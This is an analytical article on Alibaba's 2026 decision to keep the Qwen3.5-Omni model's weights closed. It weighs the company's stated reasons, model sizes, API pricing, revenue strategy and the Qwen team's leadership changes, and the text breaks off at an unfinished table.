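At the September 2025 conference, Alibaba Cloud's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said, "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen." According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies*, he planned to keep Qwen open as "the Android of the AI era" and to build a "super AI cloud" alongside it. But Alibaba presented the closed Qwen3-Max as its main new model at the same event, so Wu can't have meant that the company would open every Qwen model. In January 2026, a Qwen researcher told Xinhua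 that the team was "staying committed to open-source openness", again without saying which models this covered.

In its October 2025 price list, Alibaba Cloud told paying customers that, compared with the open versions, "the commercial models offer the latest capabilities and improvements".

### Where the break came

Developers had good reason to expect open weights for Qwen3.5-Omni, because Alibaba had published an Omni model in both of the previous generations. But Alibaba had not promised to open this one. In February it announced "additional Qwen3.5 models" without mentioning an Omni model, and the seven smaller models that followed were enough to fulfil that announcement.

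The change in March 2026 therefore affected the Omni line, not all of Qwen. In both the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations, Alibaba had sold one Omni model through its API and released the weights of another. In the Qwen3.5 generation, it sold Omni models but released no weights for them. People could still download the older open models, so Alibaba still had an open model for every kind of input, but its newest open Omni model was now a generation behind.

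Size does not fully explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba had kept its largest text models, the Max models, closed, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is many times larger than the open Qwen3-Omni. But only six weeks earlier, Alibaba had published the weights of a text model with 397 billion parameters, which may be about as large as Plus. It also withheld Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, although Flash is probably much smaller than Plus.

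Developers also had some reason to expect the weights later. In 2025, Alibaba apparently offered Qwen-Omni-Turbo for about nine weeks before it published the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. By early June 2026, Qwen3.5-Omni had been available for longer than that without a release of its weights.

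## What reasons did Alibaba give, and do they hold up?

Alibaba did not explain at launch why it was withholding the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni Is Proprietary*, a short Tech & Business item based on reporting by The Information, noted that the first reports gave no reason. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives none either. In it, the Qwen team says the model is "publicly accessible via API" and hopes it will help future research on omnimodal agents, but doesn't say why researchers can't have the weights.

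### What Alibaba and its staff said

Alibaba Cloud gave a reason a few days later to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns (Jiang, *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish*). The newspaper's *Alibaba Cloud* page dates the article to 2 April 2026. The paper headlined it "Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance" rather than simply repeating the company's line.

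Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, summarised the article. Alibaba Cloud said the Omni models were relatively unpopular with developers and cited Hugging Face download figures.

MEXC's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3.6-Plus, Challenging Top AI Models In Coding And Reasoning* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange reposted from another site on 3 April, gives a slightly different account. It says that Alibaba will not open the Omni series "partly because" developers like it less, and attributes this reason to an Alibaba Cloud spokesperson. The word "partly" implies at least one other reason, but neither account attributes another to the spokesperson. "Will not" is also stronger than anything in Hwang's summary. If MEXC's wording is accurate, Alibaba had ruled out a release only days after observers wrote that the weights were not out "yet".

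Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, gave the other explanation in a post on X. Hwang paraphrases Zheng as saying that the top priority is always to build a flagship model with state-of-the-art performance, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models is not especially important or urgent. The post was not a company statement, and Hwang doesn't say whether Zheng was writing about Omni in particular.

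Alibaba also emphasised that it would continue to release open models, Ding (2026) reported for Bloomberg on 2 April in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*. According to Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, the plans included smaller open models. MEXC reported that small open versions of Qwen3.6, the next generation, would arrive within days, but none of these assurances covered Omni.

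Journalists mostly attributed the decision to revenue. OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source*, a brief on The Information's report, describes Alibaba as wanting more money from business customers. Revenue may be the unstated reason implied by "partly", but Alibaba did not give that reason for Omni.

### Were the Omni models unpopular?

Alibaba Cloud may well be right that people downloaded the Omni models less than other Qwen models. But neither Hwang nor MEXC gives a figure or says which models Alibaba Cloud compared the Omni models with. The comparison matters because almost any line of models looks unpopular next to Qwen's text models, which account for hundreds of millions of downloads.

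Model size also affects the comparison, because small models get most of the downloads. The open Qwen3-Omni models all had 30 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 text models started at 0.6 billion. A fair test would compare Qwen3-Omni with a text model and a vision model of about the same size and age. Alibaba has not published such a comparison.

Hugging Face's figures also miss a lot of use. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* explains that they don't cover ModelScope, private copies or API requests. If a developer tried Qwen3-Omni on Hugging Face and then paid Alibaba Cloud to run it, the figures wouldn't include the paid use.

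Outsiders can't check Alibaba's comparison without knowing what went into it, and the company's other Qwen figures give some reason to want the actual numbers. TNW found that Alibaba's headline total for Qwen downloads was about a third higher than the total Hugging Face had recorded. Hugging Face also counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, roughly half of Alibaba's figure. These discrepancies don't make the claim about Omni wrong, and in this case Alibaba was playing down its own product.

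### Two models at the top of the list

Both open generations of Omni had topped Hugging Face's model rankings. TechNode reported that Qwen2.5-Omni led on 2 April 2025, a week after its release, ahead of a new version of DeepSeek's V3 model. Zhitong's *Alibaba Tongyi's 7 major models dominate the top ten global open-source rankings* (2025) reported that Qwen3-Omni was first on 28 September 2025, six days after its release. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Qwen3-Omni had quickly become the most popular model on the site. Six months later, the same newspaper reported Alibaba Cloud's statement that developers were not very interested in the Omni line.

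Both reports can be true because they use different measures. Jiang was describing the "trending" list, which shows what is attracting attention now, while a download total counts every download since a model's release.

Suppose one model gets 200,000 downloads in its first week, when many people try it out, and 5,000 a week after that. A second model gets 20,000 every week because companies have built it into their software. In the first week, the first model has ten times as many downloads as the second. After a year, it has 200,000 + 51 × 5,000 = 455,000, while the second has 52 × 20,000 = 1,040,000.

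Trending lists also change quickly and can favour novelties. In April 2025, third place went to SpatialLM-Llama-1B, a small model for analysing 3D scenes, which few developers would have needed. Zhitong counted seven Alibaba models in the top ten on 28 September, while Jiang, using the next day's list, put Alibaba's share at half, though they may have counted differently. First place shows that many developers were curious about each Omni model when it came out, but not that they kept using it.

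So the rankings don't refute Alibaba Cloud. They do make it harder to believe that hardly anybody would have noticed an open Qwen3.5-Omni.

### Would low downloads be a good reason?

Even if the Omni models had few downloads, Alibaba could still have published the new one. The training was finished and the file existed.

The best case for Alibaba's reason is that publishing a model takes work, and the benefits depend on how many people use it. A company has to prepare code and instructions, help other developers support the model in their software, and deal with bug reports. This is probably more work for a model with an audio encoder and a Talker than for a plain text model. In return, the company gets publicity, derivative models and potential cloud customers, but it gets less of each if few developers are interested.

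But Alibaba has published other models that it could not have expected many people to download. In February 2026, it released the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is too large for most developers to run, as Alibaba must have known. By late May, the model had only about one download for every 28 downloads of the smallest Qwen3 model.

The timing also fits poorly with disappointing downloads as the reason. Alibaba kept the Flash versions of Qwen3-Omni closed from the start in September 2025, before it had any download figures for that generation. It might have been disappointed by the figures for Qwen2.5-Omni, but then it would have had less reason to publish the weights of three other versions of Qwen3-Omni.

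Alibaba released two other closed models in the same week as Qwen3.5-Omni, Wan2.7-Image for making images and Qwen3.6-Plus mainly for programming. Qwen's text and coding models are popular with developers, so although low demand may have made Omni easier to withhold, Alibaba must have had another reason for withholding Qwen3.6-Plus. That reason could also apply to Omni.

The explanation also fits poorly with the "full-modality" openness that Ye Jieping described to China Daily the previous summer, because a company that wants an open model for every kind of input would expect some kinds to attract fewer users.

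### Was the model too large to share?

Alongside the spokesperson's explanation, MEXC's article argues that the best models become less practical to run on local hardware as they grow, so companies sell access through the cloud. The article presents this as an industry trend and does not attribute it to Alibaba. Hwang's summary doesn't contain the argument, so the argument seems to have come from the press.

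The closest thing to an explanation from a company executive came from one of Alibaba's competitors. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, said on an earnings call that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to APIs. Zhang also said that Chinese developers no longer needed open models to get noticed abroad. Zhang was describing Zhipu's experience, and customers may prefer an API even when they could run the model themselves.

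The size argument is easy to check, because the memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At the usual two bytes each, the 397 billion parameters of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B need 794 gigabytes. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) compared this model with the last one in the table, a small model from April 2026.

| Open model | Parameters | Estimate at 2 bytes each | Actual download |
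|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 807 GB |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30 billion | 60 GB | 70.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 55.6 GB |

The estimate is close for the first and last models. It is about 10 gigabytes too low for Qwen3-Omni, probably because the "30B" in the name leaves out the Talker and some other parts.

The Qwen team says only that Qwen3.5-Omni has "hundreds of billions" of parameters. At two bytes each, 200 billion parameters would take 400 gigabytes and 900 billion would take 1,800. Either is far too much for a home computer. If Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is about as large as the 397B text model, as its scores suggest, it needs about 800 gigabytes.

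So the argument's premise, that hardly anyone could run Plus at home, is true. But the same was true of the 397B model, which Alibaba published six weeks earlier. In August, Alibaba announced that it would also publish Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, as Zhang (2026) reported for the Global Times in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 4,800 gigabytes, about six times as much as the 397B model's.

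The argument also relies on "local" meaning a computer at home. Universities, large companies and rival cloud providers can all run an 800-gigabyte model. Size limits who can run the weights directly, but publishing them would still be useful.

### The smaller versions

Size is an even weaker explanation for withholding Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash. The Qwen team doesn't disclose Flash's size, but its technical report mentions a "substantial scale difference" between Flash and Plus. Flash is also much faster. With one user, it writes 177 text tokens per second and starts to speak 235 milliseconds after hearing a question, while Plus writes 57 tokens per second and takes 435 milliseconds. The team warns against comparing these figures too strictly because it runs the two versions on different hardware setups, but they are what we would expect if Flash were much smaller.

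Flash may be built on the open 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, as the text model Qwen3.5-Flash is. If so, it would need about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, plus some space for the audio parts. Compressed to four bits each, the 35 billion parameters would take up 17.5 gigabytes. A commenter in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage wrote that many people run models of this size at four or five bits per weight on graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory.

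This is a guess, and Flash could be larger. If it were built on the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model instead, it would need about 244 gigabytes. That is too much for a graphics card but less than a third of what the open 397B model needs. It is hard to find a plausible size at which Flash would have been too big to publish.

CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning* (2026) cites Alibaba's launch statement for the Light version but doesn't give its size. If Light is smaller than Flash, the size argument applies to it least.

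Zheng's remark about smaller, less competitive models explains more here, because Flash was less competitive. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on six of the eight tests of video with sound, and on OmniGAIA, which tests tool use, Flash scored 33.9 against Gemini's 68.9. On VoiceBench, which tests spoken dialogue, Flash scored 87.8, a point below Qwen3-Omni Thinking, a model that people could already download and that, unlike Flash, reasons step by step before it answers. A team that wants attention for the best model it can build might not be eager to publish Flash's weights.

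But most people who download an Omni model can't download Gemini, so they need to compare Flash with other open models. Flash had one clear advantage over its open predecessor in the length of audio it could process. Alibaba said the Qwen3.5-Omni models could take in more than ten hours of audio, while Halfacree's *Alibaba Cloud Releases the "Open" Qwen3-Omni* gives a limit of 30 minutes for the earlier model.

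Zheng's argument is also stronger for models the team hasn't built yet, because researchers who train a small model have less time for the flagship. Flash was already finished and on sale, so publishing its weights would have taken only a little of their time.

"Not urgent" normally means "later", and for text models the wait was short. Zheng ran a poll on X asking which sizes of Qwen3.6 people wanted, and the team published a 35-billion-parameter model in April. Some commenters on Hacker News noticed that the poll had no option for a 397-billion-parameter model and took this as a sign that Alibaba would keep that one closed. By December, the wait for Omni had lasted more than eight months. Zheng's priorities could explain a delay of a few weeks, but the longer the delay lasts, the more it looks like a decision not to publish.

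### Was voice cloning the problem?

Qwen3.5-Omni can clone voices, which could give a company a more serious reason to withhold it. Criminals can use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative or an employer on the phone.

The user supplies a voice sample, and the system passes it to the Talker as part of its instructions, along with any written description of the voice. The Talker then speaks new text in that voice. To measure the likeness, researchers convert the original and the imitation into lists of numbers and calculate how similar they are, with 1 as a perfect match. In English, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 0.833, compared with 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. It scored highest in 15 of the 20 languages in which the Qwen team compared the three.

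The model can also reproduce a person's voice in another language, so that a Korean speaker seems to speak English. The Qwen team tested 12 language pairs, and Plus made the fewest word errors in 10 of them.

There is no sign that Alibaba or its staff cited misuse as a reason to keep these weights closed. In the technical report, the Qwen team presents voice cloning as a selling point and does not discuss how people might abuse it. Tech & Business speculated that Alibaba might have been worried about "safety or competitive risks". Misuse would be a respectable reason, because Alibaba can block an API customer who clones voices without permission but can't take back a file that people have downloaded.

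Alibaba's other releases make the explanation less likely. In January 2026, two months before Qwen3.5-Omni launched, the Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, a family of text-to-speech models that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Qwen3.5-Omni may clone voices better, but anyone could already misuse an open Qwen model this way.

Alibaba could also have published the Thinker without the Talker. The Thinker alone could have processed recordings and videos, but it couldn't have imitated anyone's voice. Alibaba had released models of this kind before, since two of the three open Qwen3-Omni models answer only in text. Chang describes reports that Meta was similarly considering removing particular components from its own open models for safety reasons.

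## How would keeping the weights closed help Alibaba earn more?

Most outside observers thought Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni to make money. This is plausible, but Omni alone could have brought in only a small part of what Alibaba was spending on AI. Open models also bring Alibaba some customers.

### Who gets paid

Suppose a company wants to use an open Omni model to answer its customers' phone calls. If it runs the model on its own servers, it pays Alibaba nothing. Qwen provides a toolkit that gives people who run the open Qwen3-Omni themselves "an API-like experience". If the company rents servers, Alibaba earns money only if they belong to Alibaba Cloud. The company can also buy access from another host, which may charge less than Alibaba.

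Alibaba Cloud itself hosts other developers' models. In September 2026, it charged 2 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to its *Model inference pricing*. By late November, two other hosts, SiliconFlow and Kuaishou, were selling that model through Alibaba's platform at the same prices. A host that charged much more than the others for the same model would probably lose its customers.

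The company can't run Qwen3.5-Omni on its own servers or through another host, so every minute of a call adds to its bill from Alibaba. It can still choose a competitor's model or stay with the open Qwen3-Omni, so Alibaba gains only some of the customers who would otherwise have used the weights for free.

### A helpline's bill

The November edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* has the prices needed to calculate what the helpline would cost if callers spoke for 1,000 hours a month and the model spoke for another 1,000.

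Alibaba Cloud bills speech at a fixed number of tokens per second. For Qwen3.5-Omni, it bills 7 tokens for each second of audio input, slightly more than the 6.25 the model uses according to the technical report, and 12.5 for each second of speech output. For the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash, it bills 12.5 in both directions.

With Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the callers' speech comes to 1,000 × 3,600 × 7 = 25.2 million tokens, which cost 1,336 yuan at 53 yuan per million. The replies come to 1,000 × 3,600 × 12.5 = 45 million tokens, which cost 9,585 yuan at 213 yuan per million. The total is 10,921 yuan, or about $1,600. The table gives the same calculation for the other two models, at Beijing prices.

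| Model | Audio input (yuan per million tokens) | Speech output (yuan per million tokens) | Monthly bill (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 15.8 | 62.6 | 3,528 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 18 | 72 | 3,694 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 53 | 213 | 10,921 |

The new Flash model costs about 15% more per token than the old one, but the helpline's bill rises by only 5% because Alibaba counts fewer tokens for the callers' speech. In Singapore, the helpline would pay less for the new Flash (4,580 yuan) than for the old one (6,249 yuan). Plus would cost it 16,916 yuan there.

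These are list prices from eight months after the launch, and the early prices may have been different. LLMBase's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* lists $0.40 per million input tokens and $4.80 per million output tokens, far below even Alibaba's November prices for text. Those figures may have been an introductory offer or a mistake. The calculation also treats each question as separate. In a long conversation, the helpline's software would normally resend the earlier exchanges, which would add to the bill.

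All three models in the table are closed. Alibaba seems to have sold API access mainly to Flash, the closed version of Qwen3-Omni, even though it gave away similar models. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* lists API prices of $4.57 for audio input and $18.13 for speech output alongside the free weights of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. But those prices, and the article's prices for text, images and video, match Alibaba's Singapore prices for the live version of Flash at 7.34 yuan to the dollar. Of the three open Qwen3-Omni models, Alibaba Cloud listed only the Captioner in September. It charged the same for the Captioner as for Flash, 15.8 yuan for audio input and 12.7 yuan for text output.

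### When a customer would leave

The helpline could instead download the open Qwen3-Omni for free, but running and fine-tuning an open model on local hardware can cost thousands of dollars and takes a lot of expertise, according to the South China Morning Post.

Suppose a suitable server and part of an engineer's time cost 20,000 yuan a month. At Qwen3-Omni-Flash prices, an hour of listening plus an hour of speaking costs 3.53 yuan, so the API is cheaper until the helpline uses about 5,700 hours of each per month. That is roughly 16 conversations at once, day and night. A small helpline would therefore pay Alibaba for the API even though it could have the weights for free.

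A large helpline has a reason to run the model on its own server, because its API bill grows with every call, while a server costs the same until it reaches capacity. So open weights would probably lose Alibaba its biggest potential customers first. If the weights are closed, those customers can leave Alibaba's API only by switching to another model. A helpline with 5,700 hours of audio in each direction a month would pay Alibaba about 62,000 yuan for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

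The size of this benefit depends on how many large customers want the model. The revenue argument conflicts with Alibaba Cloud's own explanation that developers were not very interested in Omni, because if few people wanted to run Omni themselves, Alibaba had few sales to protect by withholding the weights. Both explanations could be true if Omni appealed to companies that buy API access but not to the hobbyists and researchers who download models. Alibaba has not published API usage figures that would test this.

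### Renting chips and selling tokens

Alibaba already made money from some users of open models. According to the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* (April 2026), most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue came from leasing GPUs. A customer who leased them to run an open Qwen model paid Alibaba by the hour instead of by the token.

Alibaba sells the use of models by the token, a business called model-as-a-service (MaaS). In April, MaaS made up only a small share of Alibaba's cloud revenue, and strong competition kept margins low. But on an earnings call in March, chief executive Eddie Wu said MaaS would become a key driver of the cloud business.

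A customer who leases a chip can generate more tokens without paying more, until the chip is fully occupied, whereas a MaaS customer pays for every additional token. China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to official figures reported in Gordon's (2026) Fortune article, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*. The Financial Times attributes much of the growth to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and need far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question.

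Alibaba's competitor ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already sold AI this way. It had built its cloud sales strategy around token use and kept most of its models closed. ByteDance earned more when its customers' agents did more work, while a customer who leased Alibaba's chips to run a small model might spend little.

However, Alibaba has to use some of its MaaS revenue to pay for the chips, electricity and staff needed to produce each answer. The South China Morning Post put the profit margin of Alibaba's whole cloud business in the single digits. If Alibaba kept 5% of the Plus helpline's monthly bill of 10,921 yuan, it would make a profit of about 550 yuan a month.

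Omni would need a huge number of users to make much difference to a company of Alibaba's size. Alibaba's capital expenditure in 2025 was 123 billion yuan, according to Gordon. To earn revenue equal to 1% of that in a year, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus would have to process about 113 million hours of speech and generate another 113 million. That is more than 25,000 conversations at once, all year round. A popular voice assistant could reach that level, but it is a lot for a model that Alibaba Cloud described as part of an unpopular line. The revenue argument is more convincing if Omni was one of several models that Alibaba wanted to charge for.

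Wu made the forecast before Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni, so the results Wu presented in March couldn't have included any income from the model. Even a large rise in MaaS revenue afterwards would not show that keeping Omni's weights closed had earned Alibaba more, because the rise could come from hosted versions of its open models and of other companies' models, which Alibaba also sells by the token.

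### Why Alibaba wanted the money

Ding, writing for Bloomberg, linked Alibaba's push to earn money from AI to the weakness of its e-commerce business, which faced fierce competition in China. Chang reports that analysts cited by Bloomberg and Chinese media gave the same explanation for the closed models. According to Gordon, heavy capital spending also contributed to a 66% fall in Alibaba's net income.

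In March, Alibaba raised the prices of its cloud and storage services by up to 34%. The increase is consistent with a search for revenue, but it doesn't give Alibaba a reason to prefer closed models over open ones, because a company that runs an open Qwen model on Alibaba's servers may have to pay the higher prices too. Alibaba could therefore have earned more from its cloud while continuing to publish every Omni model.

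The business press agreed that revenue mattered but explained the strategy differently. The Information's report, as summarised by OODA Loop, focuses on business customers, while Ding argues more broadly that closed models let Alibaba keep more control and charge more users directly. Alibaba also planned to build the closed Qwen3.6-Plus into Wukong, its AI agent service for companies, so the model would help sell another product as well as earn money from each token.

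The Financial Times reports that Alibaba is trying to capture more of what customers spend on AI by selling them its own closed models and building AI tools into its shopping services. It quotes Duncan Clark, founder of the consultancy BDA, who compares Alibaba's aim to becoming the "Google of China", with its own cloud, chips and closed models. Clark adds that income from models is "small and low margin for now".

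ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (2026) that developers across the Chinese industry were withholding weights because they needed money. It says much more funding was available in the United States. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but had only begun to support AI developers. ChinaTalk accepts that small open models help companies find customers abroad, but says these models can't pay for the largest data centres.

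This argument suits start-ups better than Alibaba, which could pay for data centres with money from its other businesses and the stock market. It doesn't fit every start-up either. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and an adjusted loss of $250 million, by Gordon's figures, yet Ding says it prefers to open its models. A developer short of money may close its models or, if it is little known, give them away for publicity.

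### What happened at Zhipu

Zhipu (Z.ai) is a useful comparison because, as a company listed in Hong Kong, it publishes its accounts. In 2025 its revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan, but it lost 4.7 billion yuan, or about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Gordon notes that it then raised its prices and, like Alibaba, kept some of its latest models closed, at least at first. ChinaTalk identifies one of these models as GLM-5-Turbo.

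Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said Zhipu's customers were moving from their own servers to APIs. If Alibaba's customers are doing the same, the market for MaaS is growing, but one part of the case for closing models is weaker. Customers who would rather not run a model themselves will pay somebody for an API even if the weights are free, so Alibaba doesn't need to withhold the weights to stop them from using their own servers.

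Even when customers use a model through an API instead of running it themselves, its developer may still want to stop them from using another company's API. On Alibaba's platform in November, Zhipu sold GLM-5.3 for 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, and Alibaba Cloud listed its own GLM-5.3 service at the same price. Unless Alibaba shares that income with Zhipu, Zhipu earns nothing from a customer who picks Alibaba's service. So if customers are moving to APIs, competition from other hosts becomes a better reason to close a model than the risk that customers will run it themselves.

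Zhang's remark is weak evidence about Alibaba, though. Zhipu needs to show investors that its API sales can grow, and it has no cloud business on the scale of Alibaba's. A customer who runs an open model on rented servers could be a lost API sale for Zhipu but still bring Alibaba income from leasing chips.

### How open models bring in business

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, defended free models at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025, four months before the Omni release. When an interviewer asked how Alibaba made money by being so generous, Tsai answered, "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer."

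Tsai meant the models themselves. The South China Morning Post reports that he compared the cloud business to a hotel. Most travellers rent a room rather than build a house in every city they visit, and they may pay extra for room service. Similarly, most companies don't want to install and maintain even a free model, so they rent computing power and buy extra services such as security.

The newspaper connects this to a strategy that the software engineer Joel Spolsky described in 2002 as commoditising your complement. A complement is something people use with the product you sell. If the complement becomes cheaper, more people will want your product. For example, Google gave phone makers Android for free, and the spread of Android phones brought more people to its search engine. For Alibaba, the complement is the model and the product is cloud computing.

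Alibaba had some success with this approach. It held about 36% of China's cloud market, according to the research firm Omdia. Cloud revenue had been its biggest source of growth since 2024, the year after it began publishing Qwen weights. The timing suggests that open models contributed to the growth, but demand for AI computing was rising quickly everywhere, so Alibaba Cloud might have grown just as fast with closed models.

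A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy disagreed, telling the Financial Times that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Who is right depends partly on where the people who download Qwen rent their servers. If Chinese companies chose clouds in line with Omdia's figure, about 36% of those renting servers to run an open Qwen model would rent them from Alibaba, and the rest would go to competitors. Abroad, where Alibaba Cloud is much smaller, nearly all would go to competitors, so Qwen's popularity with foreign developers helps Alibaba's reputation more directly than its revenue.

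Zhang Jiang, a consultant to AI start-ups, told the South China Morning Post that price competition also reduces what companies can earn from open models. The newspaper contrasts Alibaba's single-digit cloud margin with margins of 40 to 50% at OpenAI and Anthropic, and attributes the higher margins to those companies' exclusive control over who runs their models. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba's figure covers its entire cloud business, including storage and leased chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the best models in the world, which would let them charge more anyway.

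In an April column for Bloomberg Opinion, *Why China Can’t Quit ‘Open’ AI*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that Alibaba's move did not yet represent Chinese AI as a whole. Openness had helped Chinese developers win users around the world, and a company that closed its models risked losing some of them. The many models derived from Qwen give an idea of what Alibaba had to lose.

Alibaba could attract developers with open text models and charge for a specialised one like Omni. Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business strategies at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the South China Morning Post that most AI companies combine open and closed elements. Such a strategy would explain why Alibaba published a 397-billion-parameter text model and withheld Omni six weeks later. It would also make withholding Omni less risky, since developers who came to Qwen for text would still have open models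 to use.

### Whether a closed model can keep its price

If closed weights let Alibaba charge more, its closed models should cost more than its open ones. For short text requests in Beijing, Qwen3.5-Plus costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 4.8 yuan per million output tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus costs 7 yuan and 40 yuan for text, more than eight times as much, although the two models may be about the same size. Alibaba has no competition in hosting Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, whereas anyone can download the weights behind Qwen3.5-Plus and host them too.

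Competition between hosts may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Omni model may cost more to run, because it has extra parts and fewer customers to share the cost of the servers. Alibaba has also charged high prices for open Omni models. In September, Alibaba Cloud asked 76 yuan per million tokens of speech from the open Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, more than the 72 yuan it later listed for the newer, closed Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash.

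Alibaba later undercut Qwen3.5-Omni with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which Alibaba Cloud was selling by November for 0.8 yuan per million text or audio input tokens. At that price, the input tokens for 1,000 hours of recordings would cost about 20 yuan, compared with 454 yuan for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash and 1,336 yuan for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Text output was also cheap, at 2.7 yuan per million tokens, though customers also pay for the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

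Because Alibaba withheld the weights, no other host could have forced this price cut by selling Qwen3.5-Omni for less. But customers could still compare its price with those of other models. Alibaba may have lowered the price to win customers from ByteDance and Google, or it may have found a much cheaper way to process audio.

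## Did the change of leadership in the Qwen team lead to the decision?

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and its best-known advocate of open models, resigned on 3 March 2026, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni without its weights 27 days later. There is no direct evidence that Alibaba would have published the weights if Lin had stayed, and it had also withheld the weights of several Qwen models while he led the team. The pressure for revenue that Lin had faced may well have influenced the Omni decision.

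### The departures

Lin, also known as Junyang or Justin Lin, joined Alibaba in 2019 after studying English and linguistics. He became head of the Qwen project in 2022 and reported to Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) credits Lin with a key part in the team's open releases from 2024 on.

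On 2 March, the team published the smallest Qwen3.5 models. Lin submitted his resignation the next afternoon and announced it on X at 00:11 on 4 March, Beijing time: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who had run post-training, left the same day. Post-training is the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and work through problems. These details come from the Chinese technology outlets LatePost and 36Kr, whose reports appear in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026).

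VentureBeat (2026) reported that Kaixin Li, an intern who had worked on Qwen3.5, and Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's work on coding models, also left that week. But Hui had joined Meta in January. The confusion probably comes from his reply to Lin's announcement, "bye qwen, me too," quoted in *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit* (Haider, 2026).

At an emergency staff meeting on the afternoon of 4 March, Alibaba executives told the Qwen team that they were expanding it, not cutting it back. Staff asked why outside start-ups seemed to get computing power from Alibaba Cloud more easily than the company's own researchers. Zhou Jingren said that resources were tight and that the difference had historical causes.

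### The Task Force and the Token Hub

The next day, chief executive Eddie Wu wrote to the staff of Tongyi Lab, which includes the Qwen team. He accepted Lin's resignation and announced a Foundation Model Task Force, which would coordinate resources from across Alibaba to speed up model development. Its three members were Eddie Wu, Zhou Jingren and Wu Zeming, Alibaba's chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026).

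Alibaba also promised in the memo to keep "our open-source model strategy". It repeated the promise publicly that day and denied planning to give Qwen commercial targets tied to user numbers (Cheng 2026, China Daily). As with its earlier promises, Alibaba didn't say which models this one covered.

On 16 March, Wu set up Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that he leads. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) lists its five units as Tongyi Lab, the model-as-a-service business, Qwen (presumably the consumer app), the workplace agent Wukong and AI Innovation. The group was meant partly to help these units share computing power better. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that they had kept their resources separate, and that only about half of the capacity was in use over the Lunar New Year holiday.

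The Token Hub put the people who trained Qwen models and the people who sold access to them in the same business group. Qwen3.5-Omni came out two weeks later.

### Who replaced Lin?

Early reports disagreed about who would lead the Qwen team. VentureBeat cited reports that it would be Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind. Willison had heard much the same but had not confirmed it. In April, the Financial Times wrote that Zhou Jingren had taken control.

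LatePost gives a more specific account, in which Zhou Hao took over Yu Bowen's job, not Lin's, and reported to Zhou Jingren. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) says the same. On 4 March, 36Kr reported that Alibaba was still discussing Zhou Hao's exact role, so the version in which he replaced Lin may describe a plan that changed.

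Zhou Jingren already ran Tongyi Lab and had been Lin's manager for years. On 8 April, Alibaba turned the lab into a business unit. Zhou Jingren stayed at its head, with the new title of chief AI architect, and Li Feifei replaced him as Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026).

| Person | Before March 2026 | By mid-April 2026 |
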